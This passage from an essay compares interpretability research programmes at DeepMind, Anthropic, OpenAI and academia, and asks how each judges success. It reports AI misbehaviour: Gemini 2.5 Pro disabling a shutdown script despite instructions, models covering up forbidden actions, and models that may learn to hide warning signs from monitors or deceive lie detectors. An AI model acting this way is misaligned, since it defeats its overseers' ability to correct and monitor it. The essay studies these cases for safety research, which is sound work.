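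An approval in the record shows who was responsible, but not whether they examined the case. Syed and colleagues mention approval fatigue. An employee who approves 300 refusals in an hour can't have read them all, and the times of the approvals would make this obvious.

An investigator can test whether the applicant's name influenced the agent by running the same case again with a different name, several times if the agent's answers vary. Reading the record isn't enough to find this out, but the test needs a complete record, so the bank would have to keep the version of the model it used and every document the agent received.

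## How should interpretability research choose its problems and measure success?

The bank could use a complete record and a second run to find out what its agent did, without examining the model's internals. Interpretability researchers would like to know in advance which problems, unlike this one, need their methods, because a single project can take months. From December 2025 they published several competing answers. Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved their teams towards problems that bear on near-term AI safety. Other researchers want the field to judge work by the decisions it changes, to settle its definitions before inventing more methods, or to keep trying to understand networks completely.

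### Google DeepMind starts with a task

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped pursuing a complete account of neural networks. Models had become capable enough for researchers to study safety problems that were once hypothetical, and ambitious work, including the team's own, had made disappointing progress. Nanda and colleagues now prefer projects like Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which auditors suppressed the model's internal signs that it was being tested and learned something they needed to know before a release.

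They call the real goal of a project its "North Star". Researchers can rarely study future models directly, so they also choose a proxy task, a measurable exercise on current models. The triage developer's goal might be to find every group of patients whom the network dangerously underrates. As a proxy task, a colleague could plant such a fault in a copy of the network and see whether the developer finds it. The task is good if success would convince the developer that he was closer to his goal.

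The team came to value such tasks through its work on SAEs. In early 2024 it mostly measured how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations with a given number of features. Accuracy improved, but the team couldn't tell how small the error had to be or what a smaller error would let anyone do. In a talk about the change, Nanda said he hadn't learned much in those six months. The later test on harmful requests was far more informative because it contradicted a clear prediction about SAEs.

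Nanda and colleagues also advise researchers to try the simplest methods first, as they did when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was solving a series of maths problems on a computer and had been warned of a shutdown before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked not to interfere. Its chain of thought suggested confusion rather than self-preservation, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. That doesn't rule out every other motive, but the researchers tested an explanation and found a fix without examining the model's activations.

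For projects that start without a task, the team recommends a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, a fixed period of exploration, and then a check that the findings help with some proxy task. The team tries to learn within two weeks whether an idea is working. If no suitable task turns up, researchers may extend the exploration once. The team expects more justification for open-ended work on GPT-2 Small or on models with planted faults, whose quirks may not occur in the most advanced models.

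A proxy task can also mislead. In an example from Nanda and colleagues, a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions would do well in a simple test but miss strategic deception. A more basic objection is that proxy tasks reward tools that explain nothing. Google's probes for cyberattacks perform well without showing how Gemini recognises an attack, and a few lines of ordinary code would catch every button the web agent invents. If scores alone determine which research continues, tools like these will usually win. Barez and colleagues similarly worry that relying only on methods that ignore a model's internals removes the incentive to find out how failures arise.

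Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can test understanding directly. Researchers who claim to know why a model does something can predict how its behaviour will change in a new situation, then check. The game in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective was a test of this kind. This is a good reply, but only if researchers choose such tasks over easier ones with clearer scores.

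### Anthropic looks 6 to 18 months ahead

The main long-term aim of Anthropic's team had also been to understand networks completely, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now focuses on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

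One reason is that the written reasoning of newer models may reveal less. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also has to investigate real misbehaviour, including cyberattacks and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and explain the causes to the public. The team is therefore working on ways to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention and to trace unwanted behaviour to its source.

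Anthropic's team still does some long-term basic research. Lindsey lists work on how models think and how they generalise, meaning how they apply what they learned in training to new situations. The team also studies models' thinking at several levels of abstraction, and no longer focuses mainly on breaking it down completely into small components.

The two companies work somewhat differently. Nanda and colleagues describe Lindsey's team as following its curiosity with whatever tools are available, and using a measurable task mainly to check the result at the end. They think this has worked unusually well for that team but expect most researchers to need stricter limits.

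Anthropic has made a stronger case that it needs better tools than that those tools are nearly ready. Its investigation of the cyberattacks relied mainly on replaying the runs, while an activation verbaliser and the T-lens provided only weak evidence. A company that needs a monitor within 18 months may also start using one before anyone knows how often it is wrong.

### Judging research by what people do with it

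Orgad and colleagues propose a standard that could apply to any programme. They call research actionable if its findings about a model lead people to make decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal other than interpretability. A diagram that leads the triage developer to collect more heart-attack cases would meet this standard, but a discovery that only helps researchers build a better SAE would not.

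Actionability has two dimensions. Concreteness is how specifically the research describes an action, from "could help with safety" to full instructions. Validation is how well the evidence shows that the action is worth taking.

The AlphaZero chess study is high in concreteness because it specified which positions to show the grandmasters and how to choose them. Orgad and colleagues also rate its validation as high, but a stricter reader could reasonably rate the validation as medium because the study did not compare its lesson with another. So readers who accept both definitions can still disagree about how well a paper meets them.

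Their checklist for researchers has six steps:

1. Choose a specific problem.
2. Say who will use the findings.
3. State what those people could do with them.
4. Carry out the action and measure its effect.
5. Test it on large models and realistic data.
6. Compare it with simpler methods, look for side effects, and check that the intended audience finds the explanation useful.

The later steps are harder. In the literature survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 76% of papers demonstrated or discussed a concrete use, but few included a study with people. Researchers can easily add a paragraph about possible uses. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

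It is also hard to know what people would have done without an explanation. An SAE led DeepMind's researchers to fix a formatting problem in their prompts, but they might have found the problem anyway, so we can only guess whether the SAE made that project actionable.

Research can also take time to prove useful. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described the MLPs in a language model as a kind of memory, in which one matrix detects a pattern and the next supplies the associated information. They recommended no particular action, so Orgad and colleagues place the paper low on both dimensions. A year later, Meng and colleagues used the same idea to edit facts stored in a model's weights, and their work ranks high on both. Judging the 2021 paper by its immediate effects would have undervalued it. Orgad and colleagues accept this, and don't expect every study to lead to an action.

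### Settling the definitions first

Moshkovitz and colleagues think researchers keep inventing methods before deciding what an explanation is for, so nobody can tell whether the latest method is an improvement. They want research to answer four connected questions: what purpose an explanation serves, what properties it needs for that purpose, how to test for those properties, and how people's responses will feed back into the system. A project can start with any of the four but eventually needs to answer them all.

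Without agreed standards, practitioners often choose explanation methods for convenience or popularity. In one survey, about 53% had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 47% because it was popular. Only 29% mentioned strong research support. Those who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques and had little guidance on which suited their task.

Deep learning developed in the opposite order. Engineers built networks that worked, and theorists are still trying to explain them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply to this objection that those engineers could measure how well their networks predicted things, so they knew when a change had helped. Interpretability has no comparable measure, so more methods may only add to the confusion.

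The diagnosis is persuasive, but it doesn't show that definitions have to come first. DeepMind's proxy tasks are also meant to supply the missing signal, and a team can use one before the field agrees on what an explanation is. Definitions that researchers haven't tried on real problems may need replacing too. Moshkovitz and colleagues partly allow for this by letting projects begin with an application.

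Their exemption for research aimed at scientific understanding is fair, since studying how a network adds two numbers shouldn't require a trial with patients. But researchers could use it as an excuse if they promise to help doctors in a paper's introduction, then call the work basic science when asked for a user study. The exemption shouldn't cover such papers, because the criticism is aimed at methods that are claimed to be useful to stakeholders.

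Madsen and colleagues had called for a new paradigm in 2024, but they wanted to change the models as well as the standards. One of their ideas is to train models so that researchers can check explanations fairly. To test a heat map, for example, researchers can remove the words it marks as important and see whether the answer changes. An ordinary model may change its answer only because it has never processed text with gaps. If its training includes text with randomly hidden words, gaps are no longer unusual, and the test is a more reliable measure of whether the heat map is faithful. A doctor might still have no use for a faithful heat map.

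### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, who helped develop OpenAI's sparse models, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) that the field should keep its original goal. Speaking for himself, not his team, he gives two reasons. First, partial evidence can be slow to gather and misleading, like looking for a software bug by printing a few values at a time. A debugger, which lets a programmer stop the program and inspect its state, can expose several false assumptions at once. Second, future AI will probably differ from today's, and developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will stop working.

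Gao disagrees that ambitious research has no way to measure progress, and suggests two kinds of test. In one, researchers replace a feature's activity with activity simulated from its written description and check whether the model performs as well as before.

The other kind tests circuits. In causal scrubbing, for instance, researchers replace activations in ways that should not matter if an explanation is right. An explanation might say that a neuron records only whether a quotation mark is single or double. Researchers can then replace the neuron's activation with one from a different program that opens with the same kind of mark. If the model's prediction gets worse, the neuron was carrying other information that the model used.

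Gao admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests available, so researchers have to use weaker tests and raise the standard gradually. His evidence that this can work comes from circuits. The circuit published in 2022 for the task with John and Mary had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. His team's sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison slightly favors the sparse models, because they were trained to be readable. Gao also says neurons picked at random from these models are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits.

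Later research makes the goal look somewhat less remote. Goodfire's neuron descriptions did fairly well on a mild version of Gao's first test, and Cammarata estimates that most neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. But both results concern single neurons, and Gao wants to explain whole networks.

One reader of Gao's post called that goal unattainable because a person can't hold all of a model's detail in mind, a reason close to the compression argument. Taking one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because being certain of an answer requires proof that no other part of the model would change it. The reader saw little reason to call the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic if researchers settle for good evidence instead of proof.

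Another reader thought pragmatic methods could ultimately achieve less. If developers keep training a model to remove a warning sign from its activations, it may learn to hide the sign and keep the behaviour. Someone who understood the cause could correct it instead. This reader considered a research plan promising if it could produce useful results in ten years, perhaps with AI doing much of the work. Anthropic has a much shorter period in mind, 18 months.

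### Discoveries that nobody can plan

Gao knows what he wants to find, but there is also a broader defence of open-ended research, which is that people can rarely predict which discoveries will be useful. David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University, defended such work in his December 2025 essay *In Defense of Curiosity*, and Orgad and colleagues cite him when they accept that foundational research may eventually lead to action. A reader of DeepMind's post gave the example of Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have planned the effects of their theories before thinking of them.

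Interpretability research has sometimes helped people build better models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) cites Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 developed a way to see which parts of an image mattered to a network and used it to build a better image classifier. Researchers later discovered induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current word and predict the word that followed it. That discovery helped others design better alternatives to transformers.

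A list of successes doesn't show how many similar projects led nowhere. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas, and rarely for changing how anyone trains, designs or tests a model. Ideas can matter a great deal, as the view of MLPs as memories did, but citations alone don't show which ideas will.

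The disagreement is partly about how often curiosity-driven projects succeed. Suppose a focused project reliably produces something worth 3 points, while one curiosity-driven project in 20 produces a discovery worth 100 and the others produce nothing. Curiosity-driven projects then average 100 / 20 = 5 points, so they are the better choice. If only one in 50 succeeds, the average falls to 2 points and focused projects are better. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. A two-week limit makes the calculation harder because it may end a project just before it becomes promising.

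Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though their own team disagrees about how many. They think the field already has too much curiosity-driven work because researchers enjoy it, so the next person to choose a project should probably choose a practical one. That advice depends on what everyone else is doing, so it was more convincing in December 2025 than it is a year later, now that Anthropic has moved in the same direction.

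### Sharing people and money

Barez and colleagues divide the field into six orientations, which help identify where these programmes conflict. The table's ratings are the survey's judgements, not measurements.

| Orientation | Aim | Time to impact | Scales to large models | Resists deception by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make models safer now, with partial understanding | Short | High | Medium |
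| Ambitious | Explain a model completely | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | Describe how abilities form during training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and prevent bad behaviour during training | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Have models explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Have software do the analysis | Short | Medium | Low |

In the last column, the high rating for ambitious research is based on what a complete explanation would offer, since nobody has one for a large model.

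The "across time" orientation is the least familiar. Its supporters want to prevent faults during training instead of repairing them afterwards. In one study that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models remained resistant to learning this material even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of it. For a developer who wants to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, filtering the training data may be more useful than finding where a model stores that knowledge.

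Many projects fit several orientations. A simple probe that warns of trouble during training is both pragmatic and "across time". OpenAI's sparse models use a practical change in design to pursue an ambitious goal. Automated tools could help any of the programmes. A model's account of itself, including one it adapts to its listener in conversation, can suggest hypotheses for others to test. Nanda and colleagues would also use a complicated tool if someone had already built it, and they say that a team with ready-made transcoders should treat attribution graphs as a standard tool.

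The programmes compete for resources when they build their equipment. Detailed analysis of a large model takes a lot of computing, which someone has to pay for before knowing whether the analysis will help. Research on training needs versions of a model saved at many points during training, which outsiders can rarely get. The specialists who might spend a year on one circuit are also the people a company needs when its model attacks a real website. Barez and colleagues treat how to divide resources as an open problem that technical results alone won't settle.

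Companies and universities could reasonably divide the work. Companies have internal access to their newest models and urgent incidents to resolve, so they are well placed to do practical research on those models. Universities can study small models for years at modest cost, and have more reason to do so if companies stop. This arrangement works only if both publish their findings and companies give some outside researchers access to larger models and to checkpoints saved during training. Without that access and exchange, universities may produce detailed explanations that apply only to models nobody uses.

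### Results that would count against each programme

Each programme makes predictions that could be wrong, but its supporters rarely say what would change their minds. The table suggests a result that should count against each programme.

| Programme | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| DeepMind's proxy tasks | Methods that win on the tasks repeatedly fail on later models or in real incidents |
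| Anthropic's shorter horizon | After 18 months, its new monitors catch almost nothing that reading outputs and replaying runs would miss |
| Actionability | Papers that complete the checklist change practice no more often than papers that don't |
| Foundations first | Researchers agree on definitions and tests, but the resulting explanations help people no more than earlier ones |
| Complete understanding | Scores on strict tests stay near zero for years, or a supposedly explained model keeps surprising its researchers |
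| Curiosity | Open-ended projects lead to useful tools less often, for the same effort, than projects that began with a task |

Most of these tests will take years, but researchers could start on the last one now. They could draw a random sample of interpretability projects from 2021, including abandoned ones where records exist, sort them by how they began, and trace what people later built with the results. Some discoveries may take more than five years to prove useful, so finding that curiosity-driven projects led to little would be weaker evidence than finding that they led to a lot.
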